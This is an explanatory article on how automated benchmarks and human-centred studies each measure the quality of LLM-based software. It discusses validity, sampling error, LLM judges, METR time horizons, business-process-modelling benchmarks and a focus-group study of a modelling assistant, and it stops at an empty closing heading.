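# Automated benchmarks and human-centred evaluation of LLM-based software: what each can and cannot show about quality

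## What are the two kinds of evaluation?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, such as answers, summaries and computer code. Most people use one through LLM-based software, which combines a model with an interface, standing instructions (prompts), sources of data and often tools such as a search engine. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and programs that draft clinical notes. Before a company buys or releases such a product, somebody has to judge its quality, and there are two traditions of doing so.

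Machine learning researchers usually use automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored without a person judging each output. The automated grader, which checks whether an output is right, may be an answer key, a suite of software tests or another language model. Human-centred evaluation comes from the study of human-computer interaction. Researchers watch people use the software, interview them, give them questionnaires, run experiments with them or follow them through weeks of ordinary work. They may also ask people to judge the software's output. Few studies do both kinds of evaluation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a systematic review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and 15% covered both.

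### The model and the software around it

An assistant that answers employees' questions at a large company was one of the products that came up in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who build on language models. When an employee types "can I carry my leave over?", the software searches the company's policy documents, picks out a few passages, adds them to her question and its standing instructions, sends the text to a model and displays the reply, perhaps with a link to the policy. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The search may return last year's policy, or the rules for the Munich office when she works in Dublin. The reply may be correct but so long that she stops reading before the part that applies to her.

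A benchmark of the model covers only one step, turning input text into output text. If the developers chose their model for its high score on exam questions, they learned something from that score about how it handles a clear question, but nothing about the document search, the instructions, the screen, or what employees will type. Van der Maden and colleagues separate model-level from product-level evaluation for this reason. Their interviews also point to a practical problem with having only an overall result, because teams had evidence that a product was failing but could not tell whether the prompts, the document search or the model was at fault.

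This distinction is independent of the one between benchmarks and studies of people. Developers can run an automated benchmark on the whole assistant by feeding it 500 stored questions and checking the replies against a key, and a good key would expose the outdated policy. Paid raters can score a bare model's answers without using a product. The complaint that benchmarks ignore the interface and the data therefore holds for benchmarks of models. A benchmark of the full product still leaves out the employee, who may word her question badly, misread the answer, try again or ring the personnel department instead.

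### What "helpful" has to mean

Van der Maden and colleagues use four terms that help to analyse a supplier's claim that its assistant is helpful.

The construct is the quality being evaluated, here helpfulness. The company cannot observe helpfulness directly, so it has to define it, perhaps as employees getting an answer that is right for their own situation and that they can act on without asking anyone else. A measurement turns the construct into something observable. For example, the company might check, for a month, whether people who used the assistant then sent the same question to the personnel department. The metric is the resulting number, such as the share of questions with no follow-up within two days. The criterion is the level that counts as good enough, say 85%.

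Each of these choices can go wrong separately. Employees who give up or believe a false answer send no follow-up, so this metric would count both cases as successes. Another company might prefer to ask people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) had testers rate the information they received on a seven-point scale from "unhelpful" to "helpful", which records their impression but doesn't show whether the information was right. A specialist's written opinion of fifty answers would also be a measurement, but it wouldn't produce a metric unless somebody turned it into a number.

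In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) place an explicit definition between a loose everyday concept and the instrument used to measure it. They observe that machine-learning researchers and practitioners appear to skip the definition. Two teams can then both report on "helpfulness" and mean different things by it.

Here "criterion" always means the threshold, though some writers on measurement use it for anything one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook.

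### When a score supports a conclusion

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. On the most widely held view, validity is a property of the conclusion and its use, so the same test can be valid for one claim and not for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model's results are reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They are much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems do little to measure.

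For the employee assistant, the first check is whether the test covers the range of questions employees ask, which psychologists call content validity. If all 500 stored questions come from the company's own help page, they are tidy and all have answers, but employees also ask vague questions and some that the assistant should refer to a person. Predictive validity is whether a higher score today goes with fewer mistakes or fewer calls to the personnel department later. Only later records can show this. External validity is whether a result holds in other places and conditions, and ecological validity is whether a result from an artificial setting holds in real life.

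A study of people has to pass the same checks. If ten volunteers from the IT department work through set tasks on a quiet afternoon, the company may learn little about what a warehouse supervisor will think of the assistant during a shift.

Researchers can also compare tests with one another. Two tests of the same construct should rank products similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A developer who cites high BBQ accuracy as proof of low bias may therefore be showing largely that the model reasons well. Weak agreement between two tests with the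 same label is harder to interpret, because one may be faulty or their designers may have had different but equally defensible ideas of bias.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The review ends with 2024, so it doesn't show whether later benchmarks do better.

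### Ways of studying people, and what they cost

The argument for bringing human-centred methods to language models took shape in 2022 and 2023, as companies began to build many different products on a few general-purpose models. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, took their central idea from Mark Ackerman, who studied software for group work. Ackerman argued in 2000 that there will always be a gap between people's flexible, nuanced needs in a particular setting and what a comparatively rigid computer system can provide. Liao and Xiao wanted evaluation to measure that gap for a given use.

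Liao and Xiao gave the example of software that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write their next message. A standard benchmark compares the model's summary with a reference text, which might be a journalist's summary of a news article. But the person writing the message needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand and helps them decide what to write. Liao and Xiao therefore judged evaluation methods by two kinds of realism: how closely the test resembles the situation in which the software is used, and how closely the measure reflects what people need in that situation. They weighed both against the time, training and resources required of researchers and the burden on participants.

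They accepted quick, inexpensive tests early in development, when the aim is to discard poor designs, but thought it irresponsible for an organisation to release a system widely on that evidence alone. They also acknowledged that realism has drawbacks. The closer a study stays to one real workplace, the less control the researcher tends to have over what is measured, and the harder it can be to apply the result elsewhere. Their paper was a position paper, so it offered a way to choose between methods but no new evidence on how the methods compare.

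The table lists the main human-centred methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it observes | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | Problems that specialists find by working through the software or its output, without ordinary users | Low: a few specialists' time |
| Questionnaire | What people report about their experience, usually on fixed scales | Low for each person, and quick to collect |
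| Interview or focus group | How people explain their work, their reasons and their complaints | Medium: often about an hour a session, then transcription and analysis |
| Observed use | What people do, including where they hesitate, try again or give up | Medium: a researcher's time for each session, then analysis |
| Controlled experiment | How results differ between people who have the software and people who do not, on set tasks | High: often dozens or hundreds of participants |
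| Field trial | What happens in ordinary work over days or months | Usually highest: access to a workplace and long follow-up |

The order is approximate, since a short trial in one office can require fewer resources than a large experiment. In the middle of the range, van der Maden and colleagues held 19 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, which makes 14 to 19 hours of recordings, not counting the time needed to code the transcripts.

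An automated benchmark is usually far cheaper to repeat than a human-centred evaluation. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on such benchmarks. It acknowledged that they cannot meet every evaluation objective, but advised that they may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

### Scoring the interaction as well as the output

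A few months before Liao and Xiao's paper, a group based mainly at Stanford University put the idea into practice. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) proposed a framework called HALIE. It evaluates the whole system people use, which includes the model, the interface and the program logic that joins them, and it records everything that passes between user and system. Researchers can then score the process as well as the final output, take the user's view as well as an outsider's, and ask about preference (did you enjoy this?) as well as quality. Those three pairs give eight combinations, and the ordinary benchmark covers one of them, an outsider's verdict on the quality of the output.

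The group tried HALIE on five tasks with four models of the time and collected 1,015 interaction records. In the question-answering task, 342 crowd workers took a multiple-choice quiz, with a model's help on half the questions. The researchers also gave each model the questions word for word, with no person involved, as in a benchmark. On the nutrition questions, the model that did worst on its own was the best assistant.

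One reason such reversals can happen is that the software passed on only what the worker typed, so the result depended on how people asked. Over time, workers phrased fewer of their requests as questions and more often used the model to check a possible answer. Lee and colleagues said that reversals were in the minority, and the nutrition result rests on a pool of six questions. The models, three of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, are long obsolete. HALIE is still useful as evidence that the two rankings can differ, but it gives no estimate of how often they do so now.

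In the same experiments, users' opinions of a model did not always match how much it helped them. In a crossword task, people found one model significantly more helpful than the others. Yet the improvement in their accuracy was statistically significant on only one puzzle out of five, and on another puzzle they did worse with the model. Lee and colleagues suspected that people had mistaken fluent, confident errors for help.

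### Why the verdicts can differ

A benchmark and a study of people often measure different things, so both may be right when they disagree. The difference can be large in programming. Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (January 2025) compares a benchmark and a workplace study, both of which he considered good. The benchmark, SWE-bench, takes real bug reports and feature requests from large software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. In the workplace study, 26 engineers used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on their own projects, kept detailed logs, and reported saving about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it.

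The benchmark result does not show whether the code is secure, fast or easy to maintain, or how much time people spend debugging it. Reiter suspected that the workplace figure was inflated, because people tend to work differently when they know they are being studied. He knew of no data on whether a high benchmark score would predict a good result in the workplace. A tool could pass more tests than its rival but save its users less time, even if neither study contained an error.

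Results can differ between the two kinds of evaluation even when evaluators check the same application for the same kind of fault. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with preset prompts and with people who typed whatever they liked within a scenario. It scored the risk that an application would fail to meet the requirements of its task from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. One application, which was supposed to discuss television series without giving away the plot, scored 2.29 on the preset prompts and 4.29 with people. A meal planner did worse on the preset prompts, scoring 6.30, compared with 2.80 with people.

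Human annotators judged the replies in both halves of this comparison, so the preset half was not a fully automated benchmark. The halves differed in who asked the questions. The scores with people also include their questionnaire answers, which accounts for part of the gap, but the annotators' judgements alone differ in the same directions, at 2.29 against 3.58 for the television application and 6.30 against 3.56 for the meal planner. These are pilot figures, and NIST still lists the handling of measurement uncertainty as work to be done.

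The prompts may explain the meal planner's results. There were only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and they included a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". The testers used their own diets and preferences, which were probably easier to satisfy. A buyer whose customers have dangerous allergies would still have reason to examine the 6.30 closely, even though the testers fared better.

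## What can an automated benchmark establish?

The meal planner's score depended heavily on NIST's choice of eight prompts. Choosing the tasks is the first step in making any benchmark. The makers then decide the exact input for each task, run the system, grade every output and combine the grades into a score. Each of these steps limits what the score can mean.

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard way to diagram how work moves through an organisation, with boxes for tasks, diamonds for decisions and arrows for the order of events. A consultant might write down what happens when a customer returns a faulty washing machine, then turn the description into a diagram. Language models can now attempt that second step. The task suits benchmarking because a program can check whether a diagram follows the rules of the notation, but the diagrams are meant for people to read, so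 automated checks can also miss a good deal.

### From a written description to a score

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Business Process Modeling*, Kourani, Berti and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on 20 processes from manufacturing, healthcare, finance and other fields. They adapted two from their earlier work and wrote the other 18 for the test. Each process had a description of 79 to 230 words and a correct diagram with 8 to 26 activities. Some descriptions left open whether two activities happen one after the other or at the same time, to make the models work it out.

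Every model received the same instructions and worked examples, along with the names of all the activities in the correct diagram, in random order. Without those names, the grading program might have treated "check invoice" and "verify bill" as two different activities. The list made the grading fairer but removed part of the work, since somebody who draws a process from scratch has to decide what its activities are. Kourani and colleagues replied that in real projects people often know the main steps before anyone has drawn the diagram.

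The models wrote short programs that built the diagrams. When a program failed, the surrounding software returned the error message and prompted the model to correct it, up to 15 times. The results therefore describe each model together with this repair procedure, and a product without it might do worse.

To grade a model's diagram, Kourani and colleagues first generated every possible route through the correct diagram, going round each loop at most twice. They then calculated fitness (F), which is how much of this behaviour the model's diagram can reproduce, and precision (P), which is how well it avoids allowing behaviour that never occurs. A diagram that let the activities happen in any order would have perfect fitness and very low precision. The grade was the harmonic mean of the two, 2FP/(F + P), which is high only if both are high. With a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.2, it is 0.33.

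Averaged over the 20 processes, the models' grades ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the top. The correct diagrams scored only 0.98, because loops allow more than the two repetitions in the simulated routes. All 16 models are now obsolete, so the test's design is more useful today than its ranking.

### What the diagram scores measure

Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, built a larger benchmark that measures quality in more detail. They gave 105 descriptions to 17 openly available models, five times each, and asked for the BPMN file itself, with one chance to repair a faulty file. The 8,925 attempts took about five days on one server. A program then calculated up to 39 measures, in four groups, for each diagram.

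| Score | What the program computes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Whether the file follows the technical format, so that other software can open it | 1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't |
| Syntactic quality | How well the diagram keeps to 16 rules of the notation | If 8 of 10 tasks have labels, the labelling rule scores 0.8 |
| Pragmatic quality | How easy the diagram should be to understand, estimated from 15 measures of size and complexity | On the size measure, 45 nodes score 0.5 and fewer than 30 score 1 |
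| Semantic quality | How closely the diagram matches an expert's reference diagram on 7 measures of wording, structure and behaviour | A task with a different name from the reference loses marks |

Six of the 17 models produced so few valid files that Lauer and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The other 11 averaged more than 0.8 for syntactic quality and more than 0.85 for pragmatic quality, but only 0.53 to 0.58 for semantic quality.

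The top-ranked model depended on how the scores were combined in the last step. Falcon 3 10B had the highest average of the three quality scores, 0.782, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 0.781. But only 31% of Falcon's files were valid, compared with 97% of Llama's. When validity was added as a fourth score of equal weight, Falcon fell to last among the eleven models. Falcon's quality scores also covered only the files that opened, which may have come from the easier descriptions. Lauer and colleagues used equal weights because they had no evidence for any others, and they warned against reading the totals as a general measure of quality.

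Five experienced consultants also drew diagrams from nine descriptions each. They scored 0.52 on semantic quality, and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.50. The score measures resemblance to one reference diagram and matches labels one to one, so a consultant who splits a task in two or words a label differently can lose marks for a good diagram. A score of 0.52 is therefore unlikely to mean that the consultants got half of each process wrong.

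The consultants did worse on pragmatic quality, scoring 0.74 against Llama's 0.88. This score falls as diagrams grow, so a model can raise it by leaving out a step. It also ignores layout, which affects how easily people can read a diagram. Nobody read the models' diagrams to check whether they were clearer, and Lauer and colleagues acknowledged that human judgement might change the overall interpretation. In their text they rank the consultants first overall once validity is included, but their table gives Llama 0.82 and the consultants 0.78. Nine descriptions are too few to strongly support either ranking.

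### What fixed tasks are good for

A company can run an automated benchmark every time it considers a new model, but it could not ask consultants to draw 8,925 diagrams each time. A benchmark gives every model the same descriptions under the same conditions, and anyone with the files can repeat the test. Lauer and colleagues could therefore compare models within the Llama 3 family. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher than the 8-billion version on semantic quality (0.575 to 0.539) but lower on pragmatic quality (0.872 to 0.895). The researchers suspected that larger models draw larger diagrams.

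A large number of test cases also reveals patterns that are hard to see in a handful of examples. Many models opened a branch in the process without closing it properly, which gives developers a specific fault to work on. After trying a fix, they can run the same tasks again overnight to check whether it worked and whether anything that used to work has stopped working (a regression).

Repetition matters most for rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one request in 200. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in n requests is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. It takes about 600 requests to raise that chance to 95%. In a study with 45 sessions of one request each, the chance is about one in five. The requests must include the kind that triggers the failure, though, and a benchmark of tidy questions might never include one.

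### The tasks are a sample

A benchmark contains some of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and another set chosen in the same way would give a somewhat different score. If a system passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate in about 95% of such samples.

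With 20 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 22 points, from 28% to 72%. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 60%, it is about plus or minus 4 points. Kourani and colleagues scored models on a scale rather than pass or fail, which usually makes the error smaller. But the gap between their second and third models, 0.92 and 0.91, is far too small to interpret on 20 processes.

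Rerunning the same 20 tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a system always passes ten of them and always fails the other ten. Every rerun will give exactly 50%, but on another 20 tasks the system might pass seven or thirteen. With n tasks and k runs of each, the square of the standard error is roughly A/n + B/(nk), where A is the variance between tasks and B the variance between runs of the same task, so more runs shrink only the second term. When Kourani and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro four times on their 20 processes, its averages stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. This shows that the model was consistent on those processes, but not how well it would do on others.

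Repeating a task provides less evidence than adding a new one. Lauer and colleagues' significance tests include up to 405 paired cases from 105 descriptions, so they evidently counted repeated runs of one description as separate evidence. Some of their extremely small p-values, the probabilities of seeing such differences by chance, are therefore too small. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The new tasks made its estimates for recent models noticeably more precise.

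Comparing two versions of a system on the same tasks is more precise than comparing them on separate samples of tasks. Suppose a company changes the instructions of its employee assistant and reruns 500 stored questions, and the score rises from 60% to 62%. If 15 questions went from wrong to right, 5 went from right to wrong and the other 480 didn't change, the uncertainty of the difference is about 1.7 points. That is fair evidence of an improvement on questions of this type, though the company should still read the five new failures. If the company had used a different 500 questions each time, the uncertainty would be about 6 points, and the rise could easily be due to chance.

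All of these calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, which is seldom true. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% took all their tasks from data that was easy to obtain. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones. A thousand more AIME questions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

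The review found problems at the other steps too. Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a definition that other researchers would dispute. About a fifth required answers in a particular format. Producing the format can be difficult in itself, so a model may lose the mark even when the content of its answer is correct. BPMN files are an extreme example of a difficult format. Bean and colleagues advised benchmark makers to test formatting separately or allow retries.

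### When another model does the grading

A program can compare a number with an answer key, but it can't easily decide whether a summary is useful or whether a refusal is polite. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade such outputs. They give it the task, the output, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a judge for at least part of the scoring.

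Judges are known to sometimes favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and to give higher marks to text from their own model family. Developers can test for order bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Lauer and colleagues criticised an earlier BPMN benchmark in which a model marked diagrams from 1 to 10 without a reference diagram. They argued that the marks depended on the judge's preferences and that a judge might overlook faults, especially in diagrams drawn by the same model.

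Evaluators usually check a judge by having experts grade a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's marks, then comparing the two sets of grades. Simple agreement can mislead. If experts accept 90% of outputs, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 90% of the time and still be useless. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for this judge, because its observed and chance agreement are both 90%.

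In 2025, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen articles for their review and compared its decisions with human decisions on 50 of them. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed articles and wrong inclusions, was 84%. They considered that good enough for a first pass and had people make the final selection. But 50 articles is a small sample, and the result applies to sorting papers, which is easier than judging advice to a patient.

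Experts don't always agree either. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers answered the same questions about 46 papers, their average kappa was only 0.52. If two specialists differ that much, a judge can't match both, and a low score for the judge may mean that the question is vague. A company validating a judge should therefore first measure how well its experts agree.

Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that one label per item is best for comparing models, even if human graders make mistakes. With money for 1,000 labels, it is better to label 1,000 items once than 200 items five times. This works when the mistakes are random. If every grader prefers long answers, labelling more items will not remove that bias from the results.

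### When the answer key is wrong

In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a benchmark of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers had not appeared in print. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and they thought that using an LLM judge to compare the versions would add a source of error. For a question about the rate at which a hypothetical particle turns into light, for example, they supplied specific masses and a refractive index so that a program could check the result.

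OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and computing tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. It first appeared to have made several more mistakes, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Without these corrections, the benchmark would have understated the system's ability, more so for the best system than for one that failed the same problems anyway.

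Reviewing only the problems where a system's answer differs from the answer key misses any problem where both give the same wrong answer. Benchmark makers can reduce that risk by having a second expert solve some of the problems independently, but this is expensive. Programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench have the same difficulty, because faulty tests can reject good code or accept bad code.

The standard-error formula also works poorly near 0% and 100%. For the result of 49 out of 50, a better method gives a range from about 90% to almost 100%. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once. Several problems in electronic structure theory were linked, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent problems. For example, one early sign error by the model GLM 5.3 spread through the set.

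### Rankings and absolute scores

Benchmarks have been surprisingly helpful to machine learning, given their many faults. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it. According to daily.dev's summary of his preface, Hardt looks for the explanation in rankings: the useful scientific result is which model does better, and the absolute score matters less.

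This fits part of the BPMN evidence. A semantic score of 0.50 has no clear meaning by itself, but if strict label matching lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking can still be right. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, an invited talk at a machine-learning conference, Hardt (2024) also discussed whether a ranking found on one dataset holds on another.

Rankings are less dependable when a fault in the test affects some systems more than others, or when the scores are close. In TheoPhysEval, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems to GLM 5.3's 21 with web search, but GLM led by 26 to 25 without it. A buyer also needs to know whether the best product is good enough. A hospital that requires 99% of dosage summaries to be correct gains little from learning which of two products is better if both get about 90% right.

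### Why capability is becoming harder to measure

METR designed its best-known measure, the time horizon, to give benchmark results a meaning outside the test. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks they estimated would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

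Such progress makes existing tests less informative. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once a model passes almost all of them, the score can't show how much more the model can do. Longer tasks are expensive because METR needs people to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

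The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. As with Hardt's rankings, the comparison between models is more reliable than any one model's figure. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons.

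A second difficulty is that much valuable work has no checkable answer. Newsroom America describes two examples from METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result is a reason for caution about using LLM judges for work in which experts rely on judgement, though it comes from one unusual task. Overall, Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

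Developers can also use checkable answers to train a model by rewarding correct solutions, so the skills that are easiest to test may also improve fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. Iranmanesh (2026) argues more broadly that a dominant benchmark favours whatever it can measure, and that researchers easily overlook the rest because the field appears to be doing well.

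Chandra and colleagues similarly thought that, in physics, the systems that solved almost every calculation were poor at choosing which problem to work on and tended to propose questions about details that a physicist would find dull. They based this on their own experience and conversations, and said they could not quantify it.

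## What did five professionals notice in a process-modelling assistant?

Chandra and colleagues formed their opinion of the physics systems by working with them and talking to people. Such opinions are easier to weigh when researchers collect them systematically, as Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026) did in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*. They studied KICoPro, a chat assistant that turns written descriptions of work into BPMN diagrams. All three had also worked on the benchmark of 17 open models, so they knew what automated scores can show about a diagram. This time they wanted to know whether professionals found the software usable, trusted it and could see a use for it in their work.

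KICoPro is a research prototype from a publicly funded German project. Many small and medium-sized companies lack the skills to record how their work is done, according to *Mit Chatbot-basierter Prozessmodellierung zur beschleunigten Digitalisierung von KMUs* (2024), a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The project partners wanted a chatbot to take over the process modeller's job and produce an accurate diagram by asking suitable follow-up questions. The screen shows the diagram in an editor on the left and the chat on the right. Users can describe a process, request changes, ask about the diagram or alter it by hand.

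### How the study worked

The five participants worked for the same organisation, and all had used chatbots before. Lauer and colleagues chose people who already knew BPMN, expecting them to spot subtle faults a beginner would miss and to know what the tool would need before an organisation could adopt it.

The study began with a one-hour online meeting, in which the researchers introduced KICoPro and asked the participants what they expected from a modelling chatbot. The participants then had two weeks to try it. They received two process descriptions of differing complexity and could also enter their own processes. Afterwards they met in person for a focus group of about three and a half hours, where they discussed the interface, the diagrams, the tool's limits and possible uses. Observers took notes, and the participants wrote on a shared whiteboard. Finally, they spent half an hour on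 online questionnaires, which covered usability, trust and diagram quality and included two open questions.

The researchers used thematic analysis on the notes and written answers. They labelled individual remarks, grouped similar labels, and revised the groups by checking them against all the material until they had seven themes. They then considered these themes alongside the questionnaire scores, which makes the study a mixed-methods evaluation, although none of its numbers came from a benchmark.

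A theme in this kind of analysis does not show how common a problem was, and for most of the seven themes, the paper does not indicate how many of the five participants had the problem. KICoPro stores its users' chats, so the researchers could have counted how often people reworded a request or undid a change, but they did not report doing so. The findings below are therefore mostly what the participants remembered and told the group.

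### Easy to use, hard to rely on

KICoPro scored 67.2 out of 100 for usability, just under the average of 68 from earlier studies of chatbots. Trust came to 48.8% and the quality of its work to 54.4%. All three figures summarise how far the participants agreed with statements on five-point scales. (The averages for the individual quality statements imply about 57%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the argument.)

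The participants gave an average rating of 1.8 out of 5 to the statement that they could rely on the tool for correct results, the lowest agreement with any favourable statement in the three questionnaires. The reported spread implies that four people chose 2 and one chose 1. They still mostly agreed that the tool would do better than an inexperienced person (3.8), and they rarely found its replies irrelevant.

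One participant, P5, gave the lowest scores on all three questionnaires. Without P5, average usability would have been about 70, above the chatbot average of 68 instead of below it, so that comparison means very little. The trust result depends less on P5, because even the most trusting participant scored 59.4%, just below the 60% that Lauer and colleagues suggest as an acceptable level.

### What went wrong during use

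The participants could operate the chat easily, but they were unsure how much detail to include, how to set out a process with several parts and how much to explain about the business. Someone describing the return of a faulty washing machine, for example, might wonder whether to include the warranty rules, or whether to describe the shop's work separately from the warehouse's. When a diagram came out badly, the software offered no advice on what to change. Lauer and colleagues connect this with the design researcher Don Norman's "gulf of execution", the gap between having a goal and knowing which action will achieve it.

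Longer descriptions tended to produce worse diagrams, some of which covered only part of the process. The participants got better results by describing one part of the process, waiting for the diagram, then adding the next part. But they had to decide where to divide the process, keep track of what the diagram already contained and make sure the parts still fitted together at the end.

The professionals also thought KICoPro responded too slowly. Process modellers usually work by repeatedly trying something and checking the result, and the waiting interrupted them. Chunking probably made the delays more irritating, since a description split into six parts needs at least six replies.

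KICoPro was unreliable at changing existing diagrams. It sometimes carried out a request incorrectly, connected a new step in an unexpected way or altered parts that nobody had mentioned. A user who asks for one extra task may then have to recheck the entire diagram. KICoPro also gave no warning when asked for an element it could not draw, such as lanes, the bands that show which person or department does each task.

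When a description was ambiguous, KICoPro filled the gaps with assumptions and drew a complete diagram instead of asking what the user meant. For example, the washing-machine description might not specify whether the shop inspects the machine before or after refunding the customer. A consultant would ask, but a tool that picks one order without telling the user leaves her to discover the assumption herself, and a finished-looking diagram gives her little reason to search for it.

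Finally, the diagrams broke conventions. Some were general BPMN rules, such as giving each task one incoming and one outgoing arrow. Others were the organisation's own, such as a pattern for wording labels so that diagrams by different people would look alike. The participants expected to be able to enter such rules into the tool and have it check diagrams against them.

### Where they thought it could help

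The participants suggested five uses. The assistant could give a first draft to colleagues who know a process but not BPMN. It could check and correct existing diagrams, or turn a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a diagram. A version running on the organisation's own computers could learn from its stored diagrams, recognise processes already modelled there and reuse parts of them. The assistant could also look for inefficiencies and suggest improvements.

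Several of these hopes depend on abilities that the participants had found lacking. For example, an assistant that breaks the house rules can't be relied on to enforce them. The participants also saw a problem with giving it to colleagues who don't know BPMN, since those colleagues would need better diagrams than an expert does. A beginner may accept a diagram with a missing branch that an expert could spot and repair. This matters because the project set out to help companies without modelling skills. Lauer and colleagues acknowledge that a study of experts provides little evidence about whether the tool would make process modelling accessible to other people.

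Three participants said KICoPro did badly on long or complex descriptions. P5 had trouble using it to reconstruct a familiar process from memory. P2 felt that it slowed experts down on complex processes. Nobody timed the work with and without the tool, so the size of any slowdown is unknown.

Experts can form a better impression of a similar tool. In *A Framework for LLM-Based Conceptual Modeling*, Safan and Köpke (2025) had 17 university experts complete a modelling task with the researchers' own BPMN chatbot, and 12 of them thought it made them more productive. Their task was easier, however, in that the researchers supplied process descriptions of at most 312 words, whereas the KICoPro participants could bring in processes from their own jobs.

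### Unmeasured and unmeasurable

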